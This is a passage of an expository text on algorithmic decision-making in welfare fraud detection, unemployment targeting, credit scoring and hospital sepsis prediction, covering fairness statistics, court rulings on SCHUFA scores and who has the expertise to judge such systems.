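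In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the Department for Work and Pensions reports that the model is 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a random control sample. How often a flag is right also depends on how common fraud is. If 1% of all requests are fraudulent, about 3% of flags are right, and if 10% are, about 29% are. The department estimates that it lost between £0 and £60 million to fraud and error on £0.8 billion of advances in 2024–25, which is at most 7.5%. If fraudulent requests are about as large as others, at most about 22% of flags would be right. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate leaves out fraud that other checks stop before payment.

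### What the fairness analysis found

The assessment covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. For each group, the department calculated how often the model flagged a request and how often an employee then refused a flagged request, which the department counted as a correct referral. It divided each rate by the same rate for a comparison group, so 1 means no difference.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag is correct |
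|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

For people over 65 the first figure was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those flags were much less likely to be right. The department admitted that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" for some ages and promised to retrain it.

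The nationality figures show the same conflict as the COMPAS dispute. Flags were about equally reliable for UK and non-UK nationals, but an honest foreign applicant was more than twice as likely to face a check as an honest British one. The measure of reliability is also a proxy, since it counts a refusal as correct even if the employee was wrong. If employees were too suspicious of foreign applicants, the flags would look more reliable than they were.

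The model flagged couples 83% as often as single people, but a flag on a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be right. That gap in accuracy was wider than the one that worried the department about people in their late fifties. Per request, flags on couples led to about a fifth as many refusals as flags on single people (0.83 × 0.24 ≈ 0.20). The department still called the result "good" because both ratios were below 1. It compared only the direction of the differences, not their size. Choosing that test was a design decision about fairness, and the department made it on its own.

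The department could test the model for bias on only one characteristic protected by equality law, which was age. It asks optional questions about ethnicity and other characteristics, but fewer than 70% of the people the model flagged had given usable answers. Amnesty International told MPs that the department "may have effectively created algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination" (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). Retraining might narrow the gaps that the department can measure, but it isn't certain to work. Amsterdam dropped a welfare model after its attempts to remove bias failed.

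### What remains undisclosed

The department published an entry on the model in the government's register of algorithms in December 2025. Trendall counted 17 fields in which the department had withheld information. The entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, doesn't disclose the type of model, how many people it flags, what data its developers used or how complete those data were. The department says it withheld such details because fraudsters could use them to avoid detection.

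This is a fair argument for hiding the exact features and the threshold, but a much weaker one for hiding how many people are flagged or what share of the flags are wrong. Those figures would help the public judge the model and would teach a fraudster very little. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a charity that has pressed for disclosure, points out that people can complain and appeal if they are refused information under freedom of information law, but have no way to appeal when something is missing from the register. Secrecy about how a system works can also lead a court to stop it, as happened in 2020 with SyRI, the Dutch government's fraud-detection system.

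Confidential checks can fill part of the gap. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, looked into whether the model discriminated by nationality. It reported in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it was satisfied, based on classified material, that "nationality, or similar" was not a risk factor, and it took no further action. That rules out the most direct kind of discrimination. But the model flagged foreign nationals more than twice as often as British applicants, so it must have used other facts that differ between the two groups. Outsiders can't check whether those facts are good evidence of fraud.

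The model's benefits are uncertain as well. The department's top official told MPs in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that employees then refused (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). The department credits its fraud controls as a whole with much larger savings. The model may also deter some fraud, but the department can't show how much, because it has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances. When Trendall asked in 2026 whether the savings had exceeded the model's cost, the department did not say.

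Employees decide the requests that the model flags. The department decided to adopt the model, and its own risk and intelligence unit is responsible for the design, with no outside supplier. Lack of technical skill doesn't seem to be the main weakness, since the department's own analysts found the disparities, but it responded slowly to warnings. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that it had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The department first published detailed figures three years after it started using the model. The model differs from Australia's Robodebt scheme because an honest applicant whom it flags typically waits one extra day for the money, and nobody gets a bill for a debt they don't owe.

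### The argument for automation

That one day is part of the case for the model. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. If it went back to interviewing every applicant, all the honest ones would have to wait so that staff could find a few who were dishonest. People ask for advances because they are short of money, so a delay would harm them more than it would most people.

Benefit systems also make many mistakes without machine learning. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) covers £311 billion of benefits and pensions that the Department for Work and Pensions paid in 2025–26. The department estimates that official mistakes led it to overpay £1.1 billion and underpay £1.2 billion. People lost another £3.7 billion because of their own errors, such as not reporting a change that would have raised their payments. These figures show that an automated system doesn't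 have to be perfect to be an improvement, although they aren't error rates for caseworkers working by hand, since the department already uses a lot of software.

Some of the mistakes look easy to prevent with automation. The department overpaid an estimated £62 million because it did not take account of income from other benefits. In some of these cases, it blamed the claimant for not declaring a benefit that the department itself was paying. The auditors think these cases should count as official errors, and that better use of the department's own data could prevent many of them. This would require no prediction, because the department has the exact figure. Robodebt also matched records, but it used the wrong figure for the legal question.

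Consistency is another advantage, since two people with the same facts should get the same payment, and caseworkers can reach different decisions. Carney, a severe critic of Robodebt, accepts that earlier automation made Australia's benefits agency more efficient and prevented some of the worst errors while it was losing experienced staff. But an automated system repeats the same mistake in every similar case. A caseworker who misunderstands income averaging might wrong a few hundred people before someone notices, while Robodebt wronged half a million. Uniform mistakes are also easier to find and reverse once somebody with authority wants to.

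### Finding the people who need help most

Software can also look for people who are missing out on benefits, and a false alarm then does less harm. An agency that wants to reach more of these people can improve its predictions or hire staff to see more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) shows how to compare the two options.

Their model has three quantities:

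- β is the share of people the agency wants to find, such as the 15% of jobseekers who will be out of work longest.
- α is the share of people that staff can screen, meaning that they look into someone's situation to see whether that person needs support.
- R² measures the quality of the predictions. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect).

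The value of the system, V, is the share of the worst-off people whom staff end up screening. The researchers then define the prediction-access ratio, or PAR:

PAR = [V(α + Δα, β, R²) − V(α, β, R²)] / [V(α, β, R² + ΔR²) − V(α, β, R²)]

The top line is the gain from screening slightly more people with the same predictions, and the bottom line is the gain from slightly better predictions with the same staff.

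Suppose an employment office has 1,000 new jobseekers, of whom 150 will be out of work for a long time. Screening another 100 people would find 30 more of the 150, and a better model would find 10 more. The PAR is 3. If C_access is the cost of the extra screening and C_pred the cost of the better model, the office gets more for its money from screening when

C_access / C_pred < PAR

If the screening costs €200,000 and the better model costs €100,000, the cost ratio is 2, so the office should hire. It would pay about €6,700 for each extra person found, compared with €10,000 using the better model. If the screening costs €400,000, the cost ratio is 4, and the better model costs less for each extra person found.

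To estimate the typical PAR, the researchers first assumed that outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves. They found that better prediction has the largest effect when the agency can barely predict anything, so that even a crude model is a big advance on choosing at random, or when predictions are almost perfect and the agency can screen about as many people as it wants to find. Between these extremes, where most real systems operate, adding one percentage point to α usually helps more than adding one to R². The advantage is greatest when staff can screen very few people. If 15% of people need help and staff can screen only 5%, they would reach just a third of those in need even with perfect predictions.

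Even when the PAR is above 1, the decision also depends on cost, because adding a percentage point of staff capacity can cost a very different amount from adding a percentage point of R². A national agency might have to pay hundreds of caseworkers every year for the first and one good data scientist for the second.

### Long-term unemployment in Germany

The researchers tested these ideas on administrative records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained a model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011 and used it to predict how long people would stay unemployed in 2015. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year, which German law defines as long-term unemployment.

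The model's R² was only 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives, but it was still useful. By screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells, an office would have found 28% of the long-term unemployed, nearly three times as many as by choosing at random. Screening 25% would have found 56%, and finding three-quarters would have required screening about 40%. The PAR was above 1 over a wide range of capacities, as the theory predicted. When the researchers replaced the model with random selection, the PAR fell below 1 once the office could screen at least 10% of jobseekers. For an agency with a reasonable number of staff and no model, a first model may well be the best purchase.

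A more complex model is less attractive. The researchers compared their main model, which combines many decision trees, with a single tree of at most four questions. With the single tree, the share of high-risk jobseekers identified fell by 1% to 8%. An office could make up the difference by screening somewhat more people, and its caseworkers would have a tool they can follow that fits on one sheet of paper.

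The study measures how many of the worst-off people an office finds, but doesn't test whether the help gets them a job. It also assumes that screening someone who doesn't need help does no harm. That is reasonable for an offer of training but wrong for fraud checks or child-protection screening, where being flagged can hurt a family. So the department in London can't use this result to justify checking more people who ask for advances.

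Wrongly rating a jobseeker as high-risk can help or hurt them depending on what follows, as with Wisconsin's dropout warnings. A high rating can bring extra training, or it can bring compulsory unpaid work and the threat of losing benefits. Carney's 2023 chapter cites a study which found that a similar tool in Flanders was 2.6 times as likely to wrongly rate foreign-born jobseekers as high-risk. Caseworkers in Germany keep control over what happens to each person, while those in Australia have little scope to change the band the software assigns.

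The German model was a simulation using old records, so no official acted on it. If an employment agency wanted to use the method, its statisticians could estimate the PAR, and its managers would know what a caseworker costs. The decision about whether finding 56% of the long-term unemployed is enough belongs to whoever sets the budget, and a minister may ask for a better model to avoid hiring staff.

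## Who decides when a score settles a loan application?

Credit scoring is one of the oldest forms of automated decision-making. The people who build credit scores are often lending experts themselves, because predicting who will repay is a large part of a lender's business. But they work for lenders or for companies that sell scores to lenders, and applicants rarely have an expert of their own.

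### How a scorecard turns odds into points

If 50 out of every 51 people like the applicant repay, the odds of repayment are 50 to 1. A traditional scorecard converts such odds into points:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

The natural logarithm, ln, turns multiplication into addition. To fix the scale, the lender needs two conventions, for example that 600 points means odds of 50 to 1 and that every extra 20 points doubles the odds. Doubling the odds adds ln 2, about 0.693, to the logarithm, so

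factor = 20 / ln 2 ≈ 28.9

offset = 600 − 28.9 × ln 50 ≈ 487

On this scale, a score of 580 means the odds of repayment are 25 to 1, and a score of 620 means they are 100 to 1. The point values are arbitrary, but they correspond to real differences in risk. About 2.0% of people with 600 points fail to repay, compared with 3.8% of people with 580.

Developers usually estimate the odds with logistic regression, which uses past loans to calculate how much each fact about a borrower raises or lowers ln(odds). Multiplying each effect by the factor gives the points for that fact. If a missed payment in the past year halves the odds, it lowers the score by 20 points. Because the points are added together, a clerk could do the sum on paper, and a missed payment takes off the same 20 points whether the applicant has been a customer for 15 years or 15 days.

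Records of past loans show repayment only for the applicants lenders accepted, so nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. Developers can guess the number from similar borrowers, or the lender can accept a few randomly chosen applicants who score below the cut-off and bear the losses.

The cut-off follows from the earlier rule about weighing two kinds of error. Suppose a lender earns €300 if a customer repays a €5,000 loan and loses €3,000 on average if the customer doesn't. Lending is profitable when the odds of repayment are better than 3,000 to 300, or 10 to 1, which corresponds to a score of about 554 points. The lender refuses an applicant with odds of 6 to 1, even though six out of seven such applicants would repay.

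Refusing a good customer costs this lender €300. A customer who needed the money for a car to get to work could lose far more, but the lender has no reason to include that loss in its calculation. Knowing better than anyone what a default costs their employer doesn't make credit officers the right people to decide how much the applicant's loss should count. Lending to people who can't repay harms them too, which is a good reason to have a cut-off, but not necessarily to set it where profits are highest.

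### What machine learning and new data change

Machine-learning models can weigh the same fact differently for different applicants, instead of adding up fixed points. A model that combines many decision trees can treat a missed payment as a serious warning for someone with three new credit cards and nearly ignore it for someone with a long record. This may predict defaults better, but applicants can no longer look up a fixed number of points for a missed payment. Developers have to estimate its effect on each person's score with a second calculation, and different methods can give different answers.

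The benefits may also be uneven. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, predicted defaults on US mortgages with traditional and machine-learning models. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. The researchers attribute this mainly to the models' greater flexibility in fitting the data, and much less to the models predicting race from other data, so removing features that reveal race would have left most of the difference in place.

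Lenders can also use new kinds of data, such as rent payments, phone bills and bank transactions. This data can help people who have never borrowed, because a traditional scorecard contains little information about them even if they have paid their rent on time for ten years. But bank transactions can also reveal an illness, a religion or a divorce, so deciding how much a lender may look at involves privacy as well as accuracy.

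In April 2025, SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, announced a simpler score based on 12 criteria, with published points that consumers can add up themselves, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Its older scores drew on more than 250 possible factors.

### Who refused the loan?

The older scores led to a major European legal dispute about automated decisions. In July 2018 a woman applied for a €5,000 loan from EasyCredit, a product of the German lender TeamBank. SCHUFA sent TeamBank a score of 85.96%. TeamBank classed this as a "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan. If we read the score as her chance of repaying, her odds were about 6 to 1, like the applicant's in the example above. SCHUFA had no record of her missing payments, and she had met her mortgage obligations.

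She asked SCHUFA to explain. It told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but refused to disclose which facts it had used and how it had weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It also said that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the central question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

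Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. People affected by such a decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it.

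In December 2023, the CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. A company can therefore make the decision without lending money or dealing with the application. The ruling rejected the view that only the lender's refusal counts as a decision. Under that view, SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would not have to explain it, and the lender generally couldn't because it didn't know how the score was calculated.

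The ruling did not ban credit scores, since a bureau can rely on one of the exceptions. It also made a bureau's duties depend on how someone else uses the score. TeamBank argued that the score was only one factor, alongside income and debts, but the Wiesbaden court later decided that the bank relied on it enough for Article 22 to apply. TeamBank requested the score for every application and had a special scorecard for EasyCredit because standard scores didn't predict well enough which of that product's riskier customers would default.

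Other applicants may find it harder to prove that a company relied on their score. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned a ruling that had favoured a man whose score a mail-order company requested in 2019. The lower court had found that such a score could lead the company to refuse payment by instalments or invoice, but had not found that the company refused him. To get an explanation, an applicant in Austria therefore has to establish that a specific decision rested on the score, and the company usually holds the evidence. In Germany, the regional court in Bayreuth made this easier in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025). If a company pays for scores, the court presumes that it relied on them unless someone shows otherwise.

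### What the applicant is entitled to know

In February 2025, the CJEU explained what "meaningful information" requires. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) requires the assessor to describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Saying how different data would have changed the result may help, but handing over the algorithm alone isn't enough.

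Telling customers what would have changed the decision seems more useful than giving them the formula. Few people could do anything with a formula with 250 coefficients, but anyone can check a statement that they would have passed if they hadn't missed a payment in March, and object if they paid on time. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it can no longer decide for itself what to withhold. It must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

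On 19 November 2025 the Wiesbaden court applied this to the score of 85.96%. PPC Land's account of the 137-page judgment lists what SCHUFA has to tell the woman:

- which kinds of personal data it used, and whether they included her neighbourhood
- why those data help to predict repayment
- which factors had the most influence, in order
- how changes in her data would change the score
- why 85.96% counted as a "significantly increased to high risk".

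SCHUFA may keep its formula and comparison groups secret, but the judges saw no good reason for further secrecy, especially since SCHUFA had by then promised a fully transparent score. They ordered the commissioner to take action against SCHUFA but let him choose how. They also allowed appeals, including one directly to Germany's Federal Administrative Court.

The judgment came more than seven years after TeamBank refused the €5,000 loan in 2018, too late to help someone who needed the money then. Later applicants may benefit if the regulator can keep up with complaints. Complaints about credit agencies in Hesse rose from 503 in 2024 to 1,613 in 2025, while the commissioner's staff stayed the same size, according to the HBDI's *Vierundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz und Achter Tätigkeitsbericht zur Informationsfreiheit* (2025).

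### Germany's new scoring law

The German parliament has since made several design decisions itself. In April 2026 it passed a law on consumer credit that adds a section on scoring, 37a, to the Federal Data Protection Act. The law set 20 November 2026 as the date for the section to take effect. The section allows automated scoring under the exception for national law but prohibits scores based on any of the following:

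- age, sex or name
- address
- data from social networks
- payments into and out of bank accounts
- sensitive data such as health, religion or ethnic origin.

Under the old law, a bureau could use addresses as long as it also used other data. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the committee report that explains the new section, says this gave too little protection against discrimination and was easy to get around. The technology industry association Bitkom (2026) had asked parliament to keep the old wording on addresses and argued that age and sex help expose people who use a false identity. The committee kept the bans, but its report says companies may still compare addresses to detect fraud, because this isn't scoring.

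The law requires a recognised statistical method to show that the remaining data are relevant to the prediction. This is a sensible division of labour, in which legislators decide which facts may not count against someone, even if they improve the prediction, and statisticians test the rest. The banned bank-account data might have helped people with no credit history, but the committee judged that payments reveal too much about how people live.

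The section also entitles anyone with a score to ask which data and criteria went into it, which of them had the most weight, how much the score means and who received it. To convey how much it means, the committee suggests a Gini coefficient, which measures how well a score separates people who repay from people who don't. A credit analyst would find this helpful, but most borrowers would probably get more from the committee's other suggestion, a comparison with other people's scores.

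Applicants can also contest a decision based on a score and have a person decide instead. The committee report estimates that companies will deal with about 20,000 challenges a year and spend 15 minutes on each, including gathering the data and writing a reply. Fifteen minutes may be enough to correct a wrong entry, but it leaves little time to consider whether an unusual applicant is a better risk than their score indicates.

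Complaints about SCHUFA's new score suggest that transparency won't satisfy everyone. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), describes cases that people brought to the federation's advice centres between March and May 2026. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts complained about a score of 695. Another lost points because he regularly switched to cheaper providers. A third could correct the record of how long he had lived at his address only by paying for an official certificate. The advice centres reported cases they found notable, so the cases don't show how common such problems are.

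Some of the criteria may also indirectly reintroduce facts that the new law excludes, such as age. A 22-year-old complained that he lost points for short contracts, a short time at his address and having no credit history. He can't have had a credit card for 15 years, so points for the age of someone's oldest card partly reward being older. It is also debatable whether time spent at an address counts as address data. A statistician can measure how closely such criteria track age, but legislators or judges will have to decide how strong a link is acceptable.

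### Reasons and discrimination in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required US lenders to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refused applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons, and it is not enough for the lender to say that the applicant did not reach its qualifying score.

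With a scorecard, finding the main reasons sounds like simple arithmetic, but the official commentary on the rules allows more than one way to do it. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants. These can give different answers:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
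|---|---|---|---|
| Past payments | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| Card debt | 30 | 45 | 48 |
| Time in job | 10 | 20 | 22 |

This invented applicant's largest gap is 15 points on card debt when compared with people who barely passed, and 20 points on past payments when compared with all applicants. Both reasons are accurate, but card debt is probably the more useful one for someone who wants to pass next time. The system's designers choose which comparison to use, and few applicants will ever hear about that choice.

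The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, said in 2022 that lenders can't avoid the duty to give specific reasons for a denial by using a model too complex to explain. In 2023 it added that they can't tick the nearest item on a standard form if it wasn't the real reason. These were interpretations of existing rules, so the duty doesn't depend on them.

Federal policy on discrimination has changed much more. The act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and regulators long took this to cover disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases as little priority as possible. In July the regulator of national banks told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. In November the CFPB proposed a rule that the act doesn't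 cover it, although lenders would still break the law by deliberately using a neutral-looking fact as a stand-in for race.

If only intent counts, a lender has less reason to test its model for unintended harm. Some states still pursue disparate-impact cases. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student-loan company Earnest. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's model had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate of the college an applicant attended, and that the company had failed to test its models for this kind of harm.

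### Algorithms compared with loan officers

There is good evidence that algorithms can predict repayment better than people. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studies an experiment at a car-loan company in which applications went at random to either an algorithm or the usual human process. The algorithm's loans had default rates 6.8% lower and earned 10.2% more profit. The two performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the human process did worse on riskier and more complicated ones, where we might expect an experienced officer's judgement to be most valuable.

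Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of two banks, whose customers may differ in ways nobody recorded. But the study covers one company and one kind of lending, and it measures success from the lender's point of view. A lower default rate doesn't show whether the algorithm treated racial groups more equally.

*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) examines racial gaps in US mortgage interest rates. These gaps are hard to interpret because lenders may know about risks that researchers can't see. The study therefore uses mortgages guaranteed by the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which charge the lender a fee based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. In return, the guarantee covers the default risk. If one of two borrowers in the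 same fee category pays a higher rate, the risk of default doesn't explain the difference.

On mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more than other borrowers in the same position. The researchers estimated the extra cost at more than $450 million a year across these loans and those insured by the Federal Housing Administration. On the guaranteed loans, the gaps were about as large at lenders with fully online, algorithmic applications as at other lenders, while on the federally insured loans they were smaller in some periods. The gap therefore persisted even without a loan officer. A pricing algorithm designed to increase profit could produce such a gap without using race, by charging more where borrowers are less likely to shop around.

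The two studies are compatible because they concern different decisions. Predicting default more accurately helps a lender choose its customers, but the lender still decides how much to charge them.

### Expertise without independence

A doctor who advises on a hospital's risk model has professional duties to patients. Credit analysts have fewer duties to the people they score, and they advance by making money for their employer. Even experts can misjudge which loans will be profitable if their employer rewards the wrong results. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a British high-cost lender that assigned applicants to loan examiners almost at random. The examiners were biased against immigrants and older applicants when judged by long-run profit, but not when judged by the short-run measure the firm used to evaluate them. The researchers calculated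 that a machine-learning rule aimed at long-run profit could have raised the lender's profits and eliminated the bias.

SCHUFA's ownership of the relevant knowledge is a similar problem on a larger scale. In 2025 it issued 232.6 million reports and updates to about 11,000 business customers, and 4.4 million reports to consumers. Its annual accounts list nine supervisory board members. The chair, who joined the board in 2019, after the loan refusal in the Wiesbaden case, is the chief executive of TeamBank, the lender in that case. Other members come from Commerzbank, Targobank, a cooperative bank, a savings bank association and the retail trade. Three represent SCHUFA's employees, two of whom work in software and IT. The board therefore includes domain and technical experts, but nobody listed as representing borrowers.

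None of this suggests that the board interfered with anyone's score. Lenders also have good reason to want accurate scores, because they lose business when a score is too pessimistic. Their interests differ from the applicant's mainly on the cut-off, the use of private data and how much to reveal. Hesse's commissioner accepted SCHUFA's case for secrecy in 2020, despite having the independence that the company's experts lacked.

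## Does judging such a system require technical training?

Technical deference is based on the idea that people who couldn't build a system can't judge it either. There is a good case for this. Nobody can check a model made of hundreds of decision trees by reading it through, and some faults show up only when someone compares thousands of scores with later outcomes. Researchers used such a comparison to find that the hospital algorithm trained on costs underrated the needs of Black patients. True figures can also mislead people without training, as when police managers admired a crash-prediction system because it was almost 100% accurate.

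Governments have also managed software badly when they lacked skilled staff. The US government's health insurance website, Healthcare.gov, barely worked when it opened in 2013. *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (Mittelsteadt, 2023) cites a survey in which 87% of federal leaders thought their agencies had significant gaps in AI resources. Half of the agencies reported that earlier AI projects had failed for lack of expertise. An agency that has no technical staff, or keeps its engineers out of the decision, has to rely on the vendor's account of a product.

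### The critics of technical deference

Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, accepts that governments need more technical staff but thinks US officials defer to technologists too much. In 2023, 22 of the 26 members of the White House's AI advisory committee were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. Mittelsteadt's main example is a task force that studied whether the government should give researchers shared computing power and data. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. But the project responded to the fear that high costs were keeping smaller players out of AI, which is a question for economists. The task force's 104-page report covered that problem in two paragraphs, but described in detail how to run the service.

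Mittelsteadt also says that computing costs are usually not a substantial barrier, but that is more debatable because it depends on what someone wants to build. Whether or not the claim is right, the engineers mostly addressed the question they had the expertise to answer. The advisory committee is weaker evidence against the value of technical knowledge, because executives also bring commercial interests. Replacing them with independent engineers might improve the advice without adding any other kind of expertise.

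Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, makes a similar argument using an older case. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on sheep-grazing land in the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there and said the ban would last three weeks. In *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer*, Waldman (2026) writes that this forecast came from nuclear physicists who knew of studies in which caesium soon bound to the soil and stopped reaching the grass.

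Those studies had used alkaline clay. The Cumbrian hills have acidic, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile and the grass keeps absorbing it. Contamination did not fall anywhere in the following weeks, and in some places it rose. Farmers had warned the scientists that their plans ignored the local soil and how the sheep grazed. They also said that fencing in sheep used to roaming would ruin the experiments. The scientists recommended moving flocks down to less contaminated land, which wasn't practical. One farmer complained that the scientists thought "a farm is a farm and a ewe is a ewe". The government lifted the last restrictions in 2012, 26 years later.

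Waldman argues that one field rarely covers the whole of a problem, and that officials who listen to only one will miss what it overlooks. Waldman does not conclude that farmers should have replaced the physicists. Waldman adds that experts may play down their doubts when politicians want a definite answer, and recommends more caution where important facts can't be known in advance. *Challenging Technology Expertise*, a longer article by Waldman, examines the usual reasons for giving technical knowledge priority in technology policy and, according to its summary, finds many of them incoherent or biased.

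The Cumbrian case is better evidence for a mixed team than for local knowledge alone. Farmers knew that their soil was unusual, but a soil scientist could have better explained what caesium does in peat, and someone had to measure the caesium. Waldman's other example is a US hydrogen bomb test in 1954 that exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to fallout outside the announced danger zone. The explosion was twice as powerful as the scientists had predicted, partly because they had overlooked a nuclear reaction. Better physics and more attention to the wind would have helped.

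### Three questions about one system

A model can fail in the way the physicists did, by working where its developers tested it and not where someone else uses it. But that is only one of the ways it can fail, and they take different knowledge to detect. Anyone judging a system has to ask:

- Does the software do what its designers specified?
- Does its output predict what they say it predicts?
- Is that the right thing to decide by?

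A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. Robodebt's software did what its designers specified, but the method was faulty, and anyone could check it with simple arithmetic. The hospital algorithm predicted costs accurately, but hospitals wanted to find the sickest patients.

Checking whether software follows its specification is mostly work for programmers, who can read the code, trace the data and look for cases that crash it. Domain experts can help without seeing any code. A caseworker could work out the correct benefit for 50 varied files by hand, run them through the software and compare the answers. This works better for fixed rules, which give each file a right answer, than for a statistical model, since nobody specified that Dana Reyes should score 0.34. Programmers can still check that the model received her current wages and not last year's.

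Checking whether a score predicts what its makers claim requires statistics, access to records of what happened afterwards, and someone who knows what should count as the outcome and when it began. People can do this without being able to build the model or knowing what is inside it.

Choosing whether to base decisions on the score requires knowing what happens to people after the system flags them, and judging which errors are worse. Who has the right to make that judgement is a separate question. Whoever makes it needs the error rates, but can get them from someone else.

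### The sepsis model

The widely used sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases is a good test of this division. Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, released it in 2018. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

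To measure the model's errors, researchers at Michigan compared its scores with what happened to 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that the model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, about 12% of which involved sepsis.

The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Results from later studies elsewhere have mostly been similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering more than 900,000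 patients or stays and got 0.65, though results varied greatly between hospitals.

Calculating the percentages requires only school arithmetic. The difficulty was in deciding what to count, and Epic and the Michigan researchers decided differently. Karandeep Singh, a doctor and one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had therefore built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh didn't think Epic had miscalculated. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company disputed the study.

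A later Michigan study shows how much depends on this choice. Antibiotic orders were among the model's inputs, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospital stays, with sepsis in 4.9% of them, and calculated the model's performance in three ways:

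| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores from before that point and before staff ordered any related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

All three AUCs are correct. A buyer who asked only how accurate the model was could truthfully be told 0.87, a good result. But an alert is most useful before staff have started to act, and at that stage the model did no better than picking patients at random. Some of the drop may be due to having fewer test results earlier in a stay. The tests and treatments are also only a rough sign of what doctors suspected, since doctors may order fluids or a blood test for other reasons. Still, in 85% of the sepsis cases at least one such order came before the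 patient met the formal criteria, so a study that ignores the timing can count many alerts as successes when doctors may already have suspected sepsis.

The 2021 study had found something similar by counting the patients an alert might have helped. Of the 2,552 sepsis cases, the model flagged only 183 in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time.

### Who found the fault

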